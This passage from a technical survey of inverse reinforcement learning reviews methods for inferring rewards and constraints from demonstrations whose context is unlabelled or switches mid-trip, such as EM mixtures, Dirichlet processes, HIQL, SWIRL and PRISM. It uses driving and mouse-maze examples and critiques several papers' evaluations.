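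On an ordinary trip, the two models fit equally well. A penalty of 4.6 and a limit of b = 0.01 both produce one violation in 100 choices. They differ when breaking the rule becomes useful. Suppose a lorry blocks the lawful lane and waiting there lowers the reward by 5. Under the penalty, the unlawful lane is better by 0.4, and the driver takes it 60% of the time. Under the constraint, the driver still takes it at most 1% of the time. The penalty would have to rise to 9.6 to keep violations that rare. We can therefore tell which model is right only from demonstrations in which the driver had something to gain from breaking the rule. Real drivers may legally pass a parked lorry when the road is clear, so the forbidden action would have to depend on the traffic as well as the country.

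The choice between a penalty and a constraint matters most when the learned rule is applied in a new setting. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that rewards transfer efficiently to new tasks only if the model treats safety explicitly. But inferring constraints usually involves three nested optimisation problems. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether correcting the reward could achieve the same result, and finds a trade-off between simplicity and generalisation. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that a simpler method matches or beats earlier ones on standard benchmarks. A penalty is therefore reasonable when the driver's other incentives will stay the same, but a constraint is safer when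 they will change.

An inferred constraint can also fail to transfer to a system with different dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that methods for inferring constraints tend to learn the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves. A lorry that is too close to a junction to stop is in such a state, but a car with better brakes in the same position may not be. A constraint learned from lorries would then be too strict for cars. The paper suggests collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid.

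Many driving rules are not absolute. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns a cost for each change of state from recorded traffic, with lower costs for more likely changes. It then forbids any change whose cost exceeds a threshold. Apart from the threshold, this method is very close to learning a maximum-entropy reward with the sign reversed. The paper reports no violations of the learned constraint, but its planner enforces the threshold that defines a violation, so this result does not show that the constraint matches human rules.

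Comparisons may not be a good substitute for demonstrations here. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) finds that the Bradley–Terry model underestimates risk, because safety costs are lopsided and occasionally extreme.

Demonstrations of several tasks make it easier to recognise a constraint. A driver who never enters a street may be obeying a no-entry sign or may have no reason to go there. If drivers with many different destinations all avoid it, a ban is the more likely explanation. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) uses this idea, as do Shah and colleagues. For traffic rules, it is natural to use one reward per destination, shared across countries, and one set of constraints per country, shared across destinations.

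Sharing the constraints between countries would be a serious mistake. If the method treats every demonstrated action as permitted, a single lawful trip in Calais removes the ban on the right lane in Dover, however many Dover trips there are. The rare context then causes errors in the well-sampled one, the reverse of what happens with a common mean. A single lapse in Dover would also remove the ban, and 1,000 trips at the usual rate would contain about ten lapses. A method for inferring constraints from real drivers therefore has to allow some violations, which makes its constraints more like penalties.

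## Inferring the context of unlabelled demonstrations

Most of the methods so far need someone to record the context of every demonstration. If the country labels for Dover and Calais are lost, the trips are still good evidence of the country. A driver who keeps right at five junctions in a row is almost certainly in Calais. But we can only conclude this if we know how people drive in each country, which we would predict from the rewards we are trying to learn.

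### Alternating between contexts and rewards

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate et al., 2011) solves this circular problem with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for data with missing labels. The paper assumes K contexts, with each trip having one context from start to finish. A trip comes from context c with probability ρ_c, and the driver then follows π_c, the policy for that context's reward weights θ_c. EM starts from random values of ρ and θ and alternates between two steps.

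The first step keeps the rewards fixed and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that trip i came from context c:

z_ic = ρ_c Πₜ π_c(aₜ | sₜ) / Σₖ ρₖ Πₜ πₖ(aₜ | sₜ).

This formula omits the transition probabilities because they are the same in every context and cancel. If they differed between contexts, the formula would have to include them.

The second step keeps the z_ic fixed. It sets each ρ_c to the average of z_ic over all trips and refits each reward, counting trip i as a fraction z_ic of a trip. For the maximum-entropy model, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

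Σᵢ z_ic × (observed features of trip i − expected features under θ_c).

Suppose the current rewards give a 0.9 probability of choosing the right lane in the first context and 0.1 in the second, and the two contexts are equally likely beforehand. On one trip, the driver chooses right, right, left. The probability of these choices is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 in the first context and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 in the second, so the trip came from the first context with probability 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.009) = 0.9. In the refit, this trip has weight 0.9 for the first reward and 0.1 for the second.

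The method converges quickly when the contexts are this different. For example, a large dataset might contain three-junction trips, half from each country, by drivers who obey the local rule 99% of the time. Starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, as before, give an initial reward gap of 2.2 between the lanes. One round of EM raises it to 4.39 and a second to 4.59, close to the true gap of 4.60. If each trip had only one junction, the gap would stay at 2.2 however many rounds were run, because many different mixtures would fit the data equally well.

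EM never makes the fit worse. For any set of weights z_c that sum to 1, the log-likelihood of a trip is at least

Σ_c z_c log(ρ_c p(trip | θ_c) / z_c),

with equality when the weights are the probabilities from the first step. The first step therefore raises this lower bound until it touches the log-likelihood, and the second step raises the bound further, which pushes the log-likelihood up with it. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, point out that the second step need not finish the refit. A single gradient step is enough, as long as it raises the bound, and this saves a lot of computation because each full refit involves solving the planning problem many times.

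After fitting, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use the same formula to identify the context of a new trip. If some doubt remains, they average the contexts' rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and find the best policy for the average. This is the right choice for someone who must act without learning more. At the junction described earlier, the lawful lane is worth 6, waiting 4 and the unlawful lane 0. If the right-hand rule has probability 0.9, the right lane is worth 5.4 on average and is the best choice. Waiting becomes better than the right lane once that probability falls below two-thirds. Separating the contexts before averaging matters, because a reward pooled from the demonstrations ranked waiting last. The average is meaningful only if the rewards are on comparable scales. If a method sets the size of each reward by convention, the probability at which waiting becomes better is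 arbitrary.

### Bad starting points

If both rewards start identical, every trip has the same context probabilities, so both refits produce the pooled reward, and every later iteration of EM does the same. Random starting values avoid an exact tie, but they don't always prevent this outcome. Rajasekaran and colleagues mixed 25 demonstrations of aggressive driving with 25 of evasive driving on a simulated five-lane road. Even with the correct number of contexts, EM often put all 50 in one group and learned the pooled reward.

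*LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) chooses the starting point by clustering. It adds up the features along each trip, groups the trips by these totals with k-means (which assigns each point to the nearest of K centres), and derives a starting reward from each group. One version fits a maximum-entropy reward to the group. Another, which takes less computation, uses the group's average features as the reward weights.

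The version that takes less computation needs one adjustment for the lane example. On trips with ten junctions, drivers use the left lane 9.9 times on average in Dover and 0.1 times in Calais. Using these numbers as weights would make both rewards favour the left lane. Snoswell and colleagues recommend first subtracting the overall average, which is 5 if the countries supply equal numbers of trips. The weights are then 4.9 and −4.9, which have the right signs and happen to be close to the true gaps.

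They tested the warm start on 100 random grids, with 100 demonstrations each, where each of three kinds of traveller prefers a different terrain. On average, EM took 17.2 rounds to converge from random starts and 3.4 from the fitted warm start. The warm start also reduced the true reward lost by following the learned rewards from 6.75 to 3.70. The loss was 3.65 when each demonstration was labelled with its traveller, so the warm start gave nearly all the improvement that labels would have provided.

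The likelihoods barely reflected this improvement. The average negative log-likelihood on new demonstrations was 20.05 after random starts and 19.65 after warm starts, with overlapping confidence intervals. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that EM has many local optima that fit about equally well but whose rewards differ greatly in quality. Running EM from several random starts and keeping the run with the highest likelihood, the usual remedy for local optima, may therefore not find the best rewards.

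Their theorem about the warm start that needs less computation assumes that the behaviours form mostly separate clusters, and it bounds how much the context probabilities change in the next round of EM. The bound falls towards 2δ as the clusters move apart, where δ is the largest share of misplaced trips in any group. A small change means that EM is near a local optimum, but not that the optimum is a good one.

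Real drivers may not fall into groups as clearly. Snoswell and colleagues fitted three rewards to GPS traces of taxis in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. The fitted warm start cut the average training time from 198 minutes to 68, but the final likelihood was about the same as from random starts and the learned rewards were largely similar. The version that needs less computation saved no time, which they attribute to overlapping clusters. Between 85% and 90% of the drivers shared a preference for roads with higher speed limits, and the remaining rewards differed in the districts and types of road they favoured. Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so the experiment does not show that the three groups are real.

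### Choosing the number of contexts

EM needs to know K in advance. Choi and Kim's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012) replaces the fixed number with a *Dirichlet process*, a prior distribution that allows any number of contexts and favours large groups. If M − 1 trips already have contexts, the next one belongs to context c with prior probability

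M_c / (M − 1 + α),

where M_c is the number of trips already in that context. It starts a new context with probability α / (M − 1 + α). The *concentration parameter* α controls how readily new contexts appear. Multiplying each prior probability by the probability of the trip's actions gives the relative weight of each option.

For example, suppose that ten trips already belong to a keep-left context with 99% obedience, α is 1, and the reward for a new context initially favours neither lane. If the next trip keeps right at three junctions, the existing context has weight 10 × 0.01³ = 0.00001 and a new one has weight 1 × 0.5³ = 0.125, so a new context is almost certain. If the trip instead keeps left twice and then right, which is probably a single lapse, the weights are 0.098 and 0.125, and the probability of a new context is still 56%. With 100 earlier trips, this falls to 11%. The model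 is therefore prone to create new contexts for lapses early on, although later rounds can correct this because they reassign every trip and delete empty contexts.

Choi and Kim fit the model by random sampling. The sampler repeatedly proposes a new context for each trip and a small change to each reward, and accepts or rejects each proposal according to how well it explains the data. They tested the method on a simulated highway with three drivers with different rewards.

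| Method | Contexts found | EVD |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each trip | – | 0.52 |
| EM, up to 3 contexts | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| EM, up to 6 contexts | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior on rewards | 3.3 | 0.35 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 3.1 | 0.36 |

With the correct number of contexts, EM did far worse than ignoring the grouping. It found only 2.2 contexts on average, so it must often have merged two drivers. Allowing six contexts helped, probably because a spare context could fit a driver that would otherwise have been merged with another. The Dirichlet process did best. Part of its advantage may come from its sampler rather than from not having to know K, because the sampler can create a new context at any time and so escape a bad grouping.

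*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to neural networks, where sampling all the parameters would be too slow. All contexts share one network that turns the state into a list of reward features, and each context has its own weights on those features. For each trip, the algorithm computes the probability of every existing context and of a new one, draws one using these probabilities, and takes a gradient step on the rewards. On grids where the reward depends on combinations of nearby objects, this method lost much less of the true reward than EM or Choi and Kim's method, both of which use rewards linear in the given features.

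They also varied the true number of rewards from one to six. Versions of their method fixed at two or five contexts did worse when the true number was different, while the adaptive version was less sensitive to it. But the user still has to choose α. In a test with three true rewards, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Smaller values produced too few contexts and larger values too many, and both increased the loss.

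The number of contexts found need not equal the number of intentions. Rajasekaran and colleagues, who also used a Dirichlet process, collected 50 demonstrations of aggressive and evasive driving from a robot-car simulator. Their method found five groups, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 members. The two large groups matched the two styles. The other three contained trips that fitted neither style, which the researchers attribute to the simple controller that generated them. They see the extra groups as an advantage, because they keep odd trips from distorting the rewards inferred for the main groups. But someone who didn't know there were two driving styles could easily have reported five.

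### Networks that infer the context

Yu and colleagues, whose context-aware method far outperformed pooled AIRL, replace Bayes' rule with a neural network. This *inference network* q(m | τ) maps a whole demonstration τ to a context variable m, which can be discrete or continuous. The reward f(s, a, m) and the policy both take m as input.

Nothing in ordinary AIRL forces the reward to use m. A reward that ignores it is simply the pooled reward, and training could settle there. Yu and colleagues therefore add a term for the mutual information between the context and the behaviour that the reward produces:

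I(m; τ) = E[log p(m | τ) − log p(m)].

The mutual information between a trip and its context measures how much the trip reveals about the context. For two equally likely traffic rules, it is 0 if the reward is the same under both rules and log 2 ≈ 0.69 if every trip reveals the rule with certainty. If drivers choose the lawful lane 99% of the time, a single lane choice gives 0.64.

The exact probability p(m | τ) of a context m given a trajectory τ is too hard to compute, so Yu and colleagues substitute the inference network's estimate, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information between context and trajectory. In each round of training, the network infers a context from a demonstration, the policy acts with that context as input, and the network tries to recover the context from the policy's behaviour. They adjust both the network and the reward to make this recovery easier. In a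 version of the maze task with the barrier moved, removing the mutual information term lowered the return from −14.13 to −39.24.

As a side effect, the term favours behaviour that is more distinctive than the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues multiply it by 0.1, which limits the distortion. Even with known contexts, adding the term with that weight to a maximum-entropy fit of one lane choice per trip would raise the gap from 4.6 to 5.0, as if the drivers obeyed the rule 99.3% of the time.

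The derivation also assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. Training uses trips made by the policy instead of trips drawn from the distribution that the reward implies. Yu and colleagues prove that the two match when the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is fully trained. When the dynamics are random, the implied distribution has the same bias towards lucky paths as the original maximum-entropy model. In a maze with random movements, their method scored −17.39 and the best rival −30.58. But the random part of each movement had a standard deviation of only 1 cm in a maze of 60 by 100 cm, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform in less predictable settings, such as driving on ice.

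The two main comparison methods also inferred a context from one demonstration. The first imitated the demonstrator's actions given that context. The second, a variant of the earlier method InfoGAIL, also trained a classifier to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. When the environment stayed the same, learning a reward brought no consistent advantage. The simple imitator scored best in the maze, at −6.68 against −7.37 for Yu and colleagues' method, and the InfoGAIL variant scored best with the ant, at 871.93 against 846.18. Yu and colleagues' method scored best with the two robot arms, but only narrowly in the mug task. The methods' results differed clearly once the environment changed.

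| | Maze, barrier moved | Ant, front legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Simple imitator, old policy | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| InfoGAIL variant, old policy | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| InfoGAIL variant, new policy trained on its classifier | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| Yu and colleagues, old policy | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| Yu and colleagues, new policy trained on the reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |

Yu and colleagues' policy failed as badly as the others, and only retraining on their learned reward helped. Inferring the context is therefore enough to copy behaviour in familiar surroundings, but adapting to changed surroundings also requires a reward. Retraining takes a lot of simulation, with 5.4 million steps needed in the maze, compared with 4 million when using the true reward.

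The results also don't show how well the inference network would perform after a bad start, because Yu and colleagues avoided one by training the network together with the simple imitator before learning rewards.

### Grouping by behaviour first

In all these methods, the context inferred for a demonstration depends on the current rewards or policy, so an error in one can cause errors in the other. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) completely separate context inference from reward learning. They first group the demonstrations by similarity, then fit an independent reward to each group.

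A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, first turns each demonstration into a list of 32 numbers. In training, the network processes every demonstration twice, with different units randomly switched off each time. It learns to produce similar numbers on both passes and different numbers for different demonstrations. It also learns to match short segments to the demonstration they came from. The training uses no rewards or labels.

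The second stage links each demonstration to its nearest neighbours. If the resulting network splits into separate pieces, each piece becomes a group. Otherwise, Mone and colleagues run an algorithm that looks for densely linked communities at many settings, and keep the grouping that changes least when the settings change. The method therefore infers the number of groups from the data.

They tested the method on five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations of each behaviour. The main competing method, Ess-InfoGAIL, is based on InfoGAIL and needs labels for a few demonstrations and a fixed number of contexts. The table shows the normalised mutual information between the groups found and the true ones, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated groupings. The k-means baseline clustered the raw demonstrations. Both it and Ess-InfoGAIL were given the correct number of groups.

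| Robot | True groups | k-means | Ess-InfoGAIL | Behaviour first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (arm) | 6 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Pusher (arm) | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half-cheetah | 3 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did much worse with the wrong number of groups. Its score on the hopper fell from 1.00 to 0.58 when it was set to use six groups instead of three. Mone and colleagues also tried a Dirichlet-process method. The full version would have needed about 50 hours per round, and a simplified version put all or nearly all the data into one group on three of the five robots and scored close to zero on all of them.

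Better grouping led to better rewards than Ess-InfoGAIL's on the four robots other than the reacher, as measured by a distance between the learned and true rewards that ignores shaping. But on the same four robots, k-means with the correct number of groups gave rewards that were not significantly further from the truth, even for the walker, where its groups were much worse. Mone and colleagues report that policies trained on poor groups sometimes failed on the walker, so the reward distance and the policies' performance disagree. For the pusher and the hopper, a simple clustering of the raw data would have done just as well as the transformer.

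### Different behaviour, same reward

Grouping demonstrations by similar behaviour can separate ones that share a reward. On the reacher, the method found twelve groups for six goals, because the arm can reach each goal with its elbow bent either way. The true reward depends only on the distance from the fingertip to the goal, so it is the same for both elbow positions.

Mone and colleagues regard the finer grouping as a discovery because it lets a user choose how the arm bends. But the twelve inferred rewards were less accurate, with an average distance from the true reward of 0.71, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six groups. Each one penalised the other way of bending the elbow. Combining the two rewards for each goal, by taking the higher one in each situation, reduced the distance to 0.54. This requires knowing which groups share a goal, which can't be determined from the grouping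 alone.

A mixture of rewards can avoid such a split. Suppose a driver has two equally good routes to the ferry, one along the coast and one inland, picks between them at random, and takes each on five of ten trips. Grouping the trips by behaviour would probably separate the routes and infer one reward that favours the coast and another that favours the inland road. Under a Dirichlet process with α = 1 and a uniform prior on the probability of taking the coast road, a single reward for all ten trips is about eight times as probable as this split. With 20 trips, it is about 29 times as probable. EM with K fixed at 2 doesn't favour the single reward, because one indifferent reward and two equally common contexts that each determine the route both give each trip a probability of ½, so their likelihoods are equal.

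### Similar behaviour, different rewards

The opposite case favours mixtures even more. Suppose one group of drivers wants the fastest road and another wants the most scenic one. At nine of ten junctions, the same road is both. At the tenth, the roads differ, and each group takes its preferred one 99% of the time. Once a mixture has learned the two rewards, that single choice gives odds of 99 to 1 on which group a driver belongs to, while the other nine give no information. A method that compares whole trips has to separate two sets of nearly identical routes. Its network has learned to tell every trip from every other, so differences in speed or traffic could easily outweigh the one choice that distinguishes the groups.

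Mone and colleagues did not test a case like this, since their robots aimed for different places or moved in different directions. Learning the two rewards with EM would also be hard. The trips' features overlap heavily, as the Porto taxis' did, so a warm start from clustering would help less. And if no recorded trip passes the tenth junction, neither approach can separate the groups.

For unlabelled driving data, it therefore seems sensible to start from behavioural groups and let EM move trips between them, as Snoswell and colleagues do. EM won't merge two groups that share a reward, so we also need to check whether a single reward fitted to each pair of groups predicts new trips as well as the two separate rewards do. A single reward would pass this check for the coast and inland routes but not for Dover and Calais.

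## Rewards that switch within a single demonstration

A trip from Dover to Calais has no single context. Suppose the driver passes five junctions on each side of the Channel and obeys the local rule at all ten. A mixture method that assigns one context to the whole trip has to treat five of these choices as lapses, whichever context it picks. The trip therefore gets half weight in fitting each reward and adds equal numbers of left-lane and right-lane choices to both. If every trip were like this, both fitted reward gaps would be zero.

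When the reward can switch within a demonstration, each step needs its own context value. But a method that lets the context change freely could explain each mistake by the demonstrator as a brief switch to another context, so it also needs an assumption that limits switching.

The driver may also anticipate the switch. At the last junction before the border, the left lane is still worth 4.6 more under the local rule. If arriving in the right lane is worth 3 to the driver, the gap falls to 1.6 and the driver keeps left only 83% of the time. The first four models below compute the policy at each step as if the current reward would last forever, so fitting them to this driver's behavior would wrongly suggest a weak lane preference or an early switch.

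### Smooth changes and sudden switches

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change smoothly. Their model, DIRL, has a few *goal maps* u_k, each of which assigns a reward to every state, and a weight α for each map at each time step:

r_t(s) = Σₖ α_k,t u_k(s), with α_k,t = α_k,t−1 + a small random change.

The fit alternates between gradient steps on the maps and gradient steps on the weights, and it penalizes large changes in the weights. Each time step has its own reward, so every update requires solving one planning problem per time step. Fitting about 4,000 decisions by mice in a 127-node maze took 20 minutes on a laptop.

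All demonstrations share the same weights at a given time step. If half the drivers had crossed the border by step 20, the weights for that step would produce a pooled reward with no lane preference. Ashwood and colleagues avoided this problem by first clustering similar mouse paths.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume sudden switches instead. In their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), the context follows a Markov chain, so its next value depends only on its current one. A table Λ gives the probability Λ_ij of moving from context i to context j. A forward pass through the trip computes

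F_t(i) = π_i(a_t | s_t) Σⱼ F_t−1(j) Λ_ji,

the probability of the choices so far with the driver now in context i. (As before, this leaves out the known transition probabilities of the states.) A backward pass does the same for later choices, and multiplying the two gives the relative probability of each context at each step.

For example, suppose that the driver is known to have been in Dover until now, obeys the local rule 99% of the time, and has a 1% chance of switching country between junctions. If the driver then takes the right lane, a lapse and a border crossing are equally likely. The probability that the driver had already crossed when making that choice rises to 98% if the next choice is also the right lane and falls to 2% if it is the left lane.

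HIQL then sets Λ_ij to the expected number of moves from i to j divided by the expected number of steps that start in i. It also refits each reward to the steps that probably belong to it. For a trip of n steps and K contexts, the two passes take time proportional to nK².

Zhu and colleagues compared HIQL with DIRL on a five-by-five grid, where an agent heading for the far corner sometimes gave up and turned back after hitting a barrier. HIQL predicted new trajectories better, and its estimate of the probability that the agent had given up was close to the true value at each step. DIRL's estimate was too high early on and too low later. HIQL also predicted the mice's behavior better, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that sudden switches probably describe animals' intentions better than smooth changes.

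Two features of the comparison weaken that conclusion. HIQL already beat DIRL in the grid when each had a single fixed reward, so part of its advantage comes from how it fits rewards. The researchers also ran HIQL from ten random starting points and kept the run that scored best on the test data, which inflates its results.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, argue for modelling change as continuous. An animal can groom itself while turning, so they model behaviour as a mixture of reusable components whose weights vary over time. Traffic rules don't mix in this way, so sudden switches suit the driver, even if continuous change turns out to suit mice better.

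### Switches that depend on place and history

HIQL's switching probabilities are the same everywhere, but the traffic rule changes only at the border. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets these probabilities depend on the state. Its model, SWIRL, could learn that switches happen at the ferry terminal. SWIRL also lets the reward depend on the last L states instead of only the current one. It runs the same forward and backward passes as HIQL, then takes gradient steps on the rewards and switching probabilities.

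Longer histories take more computation. With L = 2, the 127-node maze has 127² = 16,129 possible pairs of states. Ke and colleagues report 15 to 30 minutes on a graphics processor for L = 2, and two to three hours for L = 4 in the maze.

In a simulated grid where an agent could drink only once per visit to a water port, SWIRL recovered the rewards accurately only when it had both state-dependent switching and a two-state history. But in recordings of mice wandering an empty arena, adding the previous state to the reward made predictions worse. Ke and colleagues suspect this was because their preprocessing made the time between recorded states uneven.

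*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the table of switching probabilities with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of its inputs so far. The model, PRISM, therefore needs no fixed history length.

| Model | What it infers | How it updates the context | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRL | Goal maps, and their weights at each time step | Gradient steps on the weights | One planning problem per time step |
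| HIQL | Rewards and one table of switching probabilities | Forward and backward passes | nK² per trip |
| SWIRL | Rewards over the last L states, and switching probabilities for each state | Forward and backward passes | nK² per trip, plus planning over histories of L states |
| PRISM | Rewards and a recurrent network | Network output times action probability, separately at each step | nK per trip, plus training the network |

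### PRISM step by step

PRISM uses EM, and each round has three parts. The first computes the probability w_i,k that step i belongs to context k. If the network gives context k the probability f_i,k, then

w_i,k = f_i,k π_k(a_i | s_i) / Σⱼ f_i,j π_j(a_i | s_i).

Suppose the network gives Dover a probability of 0.7 and Calais 0.3, and the driver takes the right lane. The products are 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 and 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297, so this step belongs to Calais with probability 0.98.

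There is no backward pass, so later choices do not affect this probability. In the earlier example, a first right-lane choice would get the same context probabilities whether the next choice was left or right. Leaving out the backward pass saves little time. In the mouse maze, this part of the computation took 0.03 of the 1.92 seconds per round.

The second part refits the rewards. Sheng and colleagues prove that once the w_i,k are fixed, the EM objective splits into one term for the network and one for each reward. The term for context k is

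Σᵢ w_i,k log π_k(a_i | s_i),

which involves no other reward, so each fit is a separate IRL problem with weighted steps. To solve it, PRISM and HIQL both use *inverse action-value iteration*. This method estimates the policy from weighted action counts, then solves a set of linear equations in each state so that differences in value equal the log odds of the actions, as in the maximum-entropy model. Unlike that model, this method assumes that the driver will choose the best action at every later step.

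The third part trains the network to reproduce the w_i,k. Its loss is

−Σᵢ Σₖ w_i,k log f_i,k + λ₁ Σᵢ Σₖ w_i,k |f_i,k − f_i−1,k| + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(f_i−1 ‖ f_i).

The last two terms are smoothness penalties. One penalises the size of each change in the context probabilities, and the other uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. For the mouse maze, Sheng and colleagues set λ₁ = 2.22 and λ₂ = 1.48.

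With these values, moving from 90% Dover to 90% Calais adds a penalty of 4.4. If the driver has started taking the right lane while the network still favours Dover, each right-lane choice belongs to Calais with probability 0.92. Switching the network's output to Calais lowers the first term by 1.8 per right-lane choice, so the total reduction exceeds the penalty only if at least three such choices follow.

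Both penalties were zero in all the other experiments. With a nonzero penalty, the network no longer maximises the EM objective, so the usual guarantee that EM never makes the fit worse does not apply to the maze results.

### A frustrated agent, thirsty mice and robot arms

Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a grid where an agent becomes frustrated. A hidden counter c rises by one each time the agent hits a barrier. The agent has a probability of 0.15c, capped at 0.9, of switching between heading for its goal and giving up, and the counter returns to zero after a switch. HIQL's Markov chain cannot represent this, because the chance of switching depends on how many barriers the agent has hit.

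PRISM had the highest log-likelihood on new trajectories, closely followed by HIQL. The EVD, or true reward lost, also favoured PRISM only slightly.

| Method | EVD, heading for the goal | EVD, giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| HIQL | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| Single reward, same solver | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |

Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest EVD under both intentions, but the single reward did better when the agent was heading for its goal. The test therefore shows that switching helps mainly after the agent gives up, and that remembering the barriers helps at most a little.

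The mouse data come from ten thirsty mice that moved freely through the 127-node maze in the dark for seven hours. One end node supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. Ke and colleagues divided the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, and Sheng and colleagues used the same division. Both methods found three contexts: seeking water, going home and exploring.

On held-out trajectories, the log-likelihood was −0.65 for PRISM, −0.73 for SWIRL with a two-state history, and −0.87 for a single reward. If these are natural logarithms averaged over choices, as their size suggests, the typical probability of the mouse's actual choice was 52%, 48% and 42%, respectively. SWIRL could probably have done better with a longer history, because Ke and colleagues found that histories of three or four states predicted these mice better than two.

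The third data set, BridgeData V2, contains recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely. Sheng and colleagues sorted the camera images into 2,048 groups, which served as states, and the movements into 32 groups, which served as actions. With four contexts, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. The researchers named these phases by looking at the results and had no true labels to check them against.

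### Whether the score uses the action it predicts

In the tabular experiments, PRISM's network computes the context probabilities f_i,k from both the current state and the current action. This causes a problem if the test score is the log of Σₖ f_i,k π_k(a_i | s_i), the natural formula for this model, because the network has already received the action that the score is supposed to predict.

Suppose a driver chooses between the left and right lanes at random, with equal probability. A prediction made without seeing the choice can't have an average log probability above log 0.5 = −0.69. But a network that receives the lane choice as input can select the keep-left context whenever the driver goes left and the keep-right context whenever the driver goes right. Each choice is then assigned a probability of 0.99, for a log probability of −0.01. The values for the two lanes add up to 1.98, so they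 don't form a valid probability distribution.

Sheng and colleagues do not give a formula for their test log-likelihood, so we can't tell from the text whether this happened, but their results offer a clue. A network that receives the action can sort the actions into K equally common groups and assign a context to each, which multiplies every action's apparent probability by K. This raises the score by log K, the most that receiving the action can add. The table compares log K with the improvement over a single context.

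| Number of contexts K | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log K | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 |
| Improvement, robot data | 0.71 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.70 |
| Improvement, mouse maze | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The robot results follow log K very closely. A model that doesn't sort actions could match it by coincidence, but the four robot contexts also look like groups of similar movements, as they would if the network were sorting actions. In the paper, the network's input for visual tasks can be the output of an image encoder, which would not include the action, but the appendix describes the input as the state and action together.

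The improvements in the maze are much smaller, perhaps because the smoothness penalties discourage the network from changing context with every action. But PRISM's lead over SWIRL is only 0.08, so even a small effect could explain it. Ke and colleagues compute SWIRL's score from the forward pass, which predicts each context from the previous context and state, before using the new action. The maze scores therefore don't show that PRISM predicts the mice's actions better than SWIRL. Testing that would require repeating the comparison with a network that receives only earlier actions.

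The problem may also affect the rewards, because the formula for w_i,k uses the current action twice, once in the network's output and once in the policy. The EVD results in the grid are more reliable evidence because they compare the learned rewards with the true ones. PRISM's advantage over HIQL was small in those results.

### Finding the fewest switches

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the time-varying reward that explains the behaviour while switching as few times as possible. They assume known transition probabilities, a fixed number of steps T, and an agent that follows the maximum-entropy policy and knows in advance how its reward will change. In the basic version, the algorithm receives the exact policy π_t(a | s) for every state and time step.

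Many reward sequences fit such a policy. For any choice of state values v_t with v_T = 0, the rewards

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + v_t(s) − γ E[v_t+1(s′) | s, a]

produce exactly the observed behaviour. Most choices of v_t make the reward change at every step.

The algorithm starts at the end of the demonstration and finds the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain. It then repeats this on the earlier steps until it reaches the start. A binary search finds where each stretch begins, and tests each candidate by checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution. For a demonstration with T steps and k switches, the number of tests is proportional to k log T.

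Shehab and colleagues prove that the result has the fewest possible switches and that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Making each stretch as long as possible is safe because any part of an explainable stretch is also explainable. The stretch after it fixes the values at its end, but this does not restrict its length either. If those values change by δ(s), adding the shaping term δ(s) − γE[δ(s′) | s, a] to the reward at every step compensates. (The published proof corrects only the last step, which would itself make the reward vary over time, but the shaping term repairs it.)

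The guarantee covers the number of switches, not their timing. Other solutions may have equally few switches but place some of them later.

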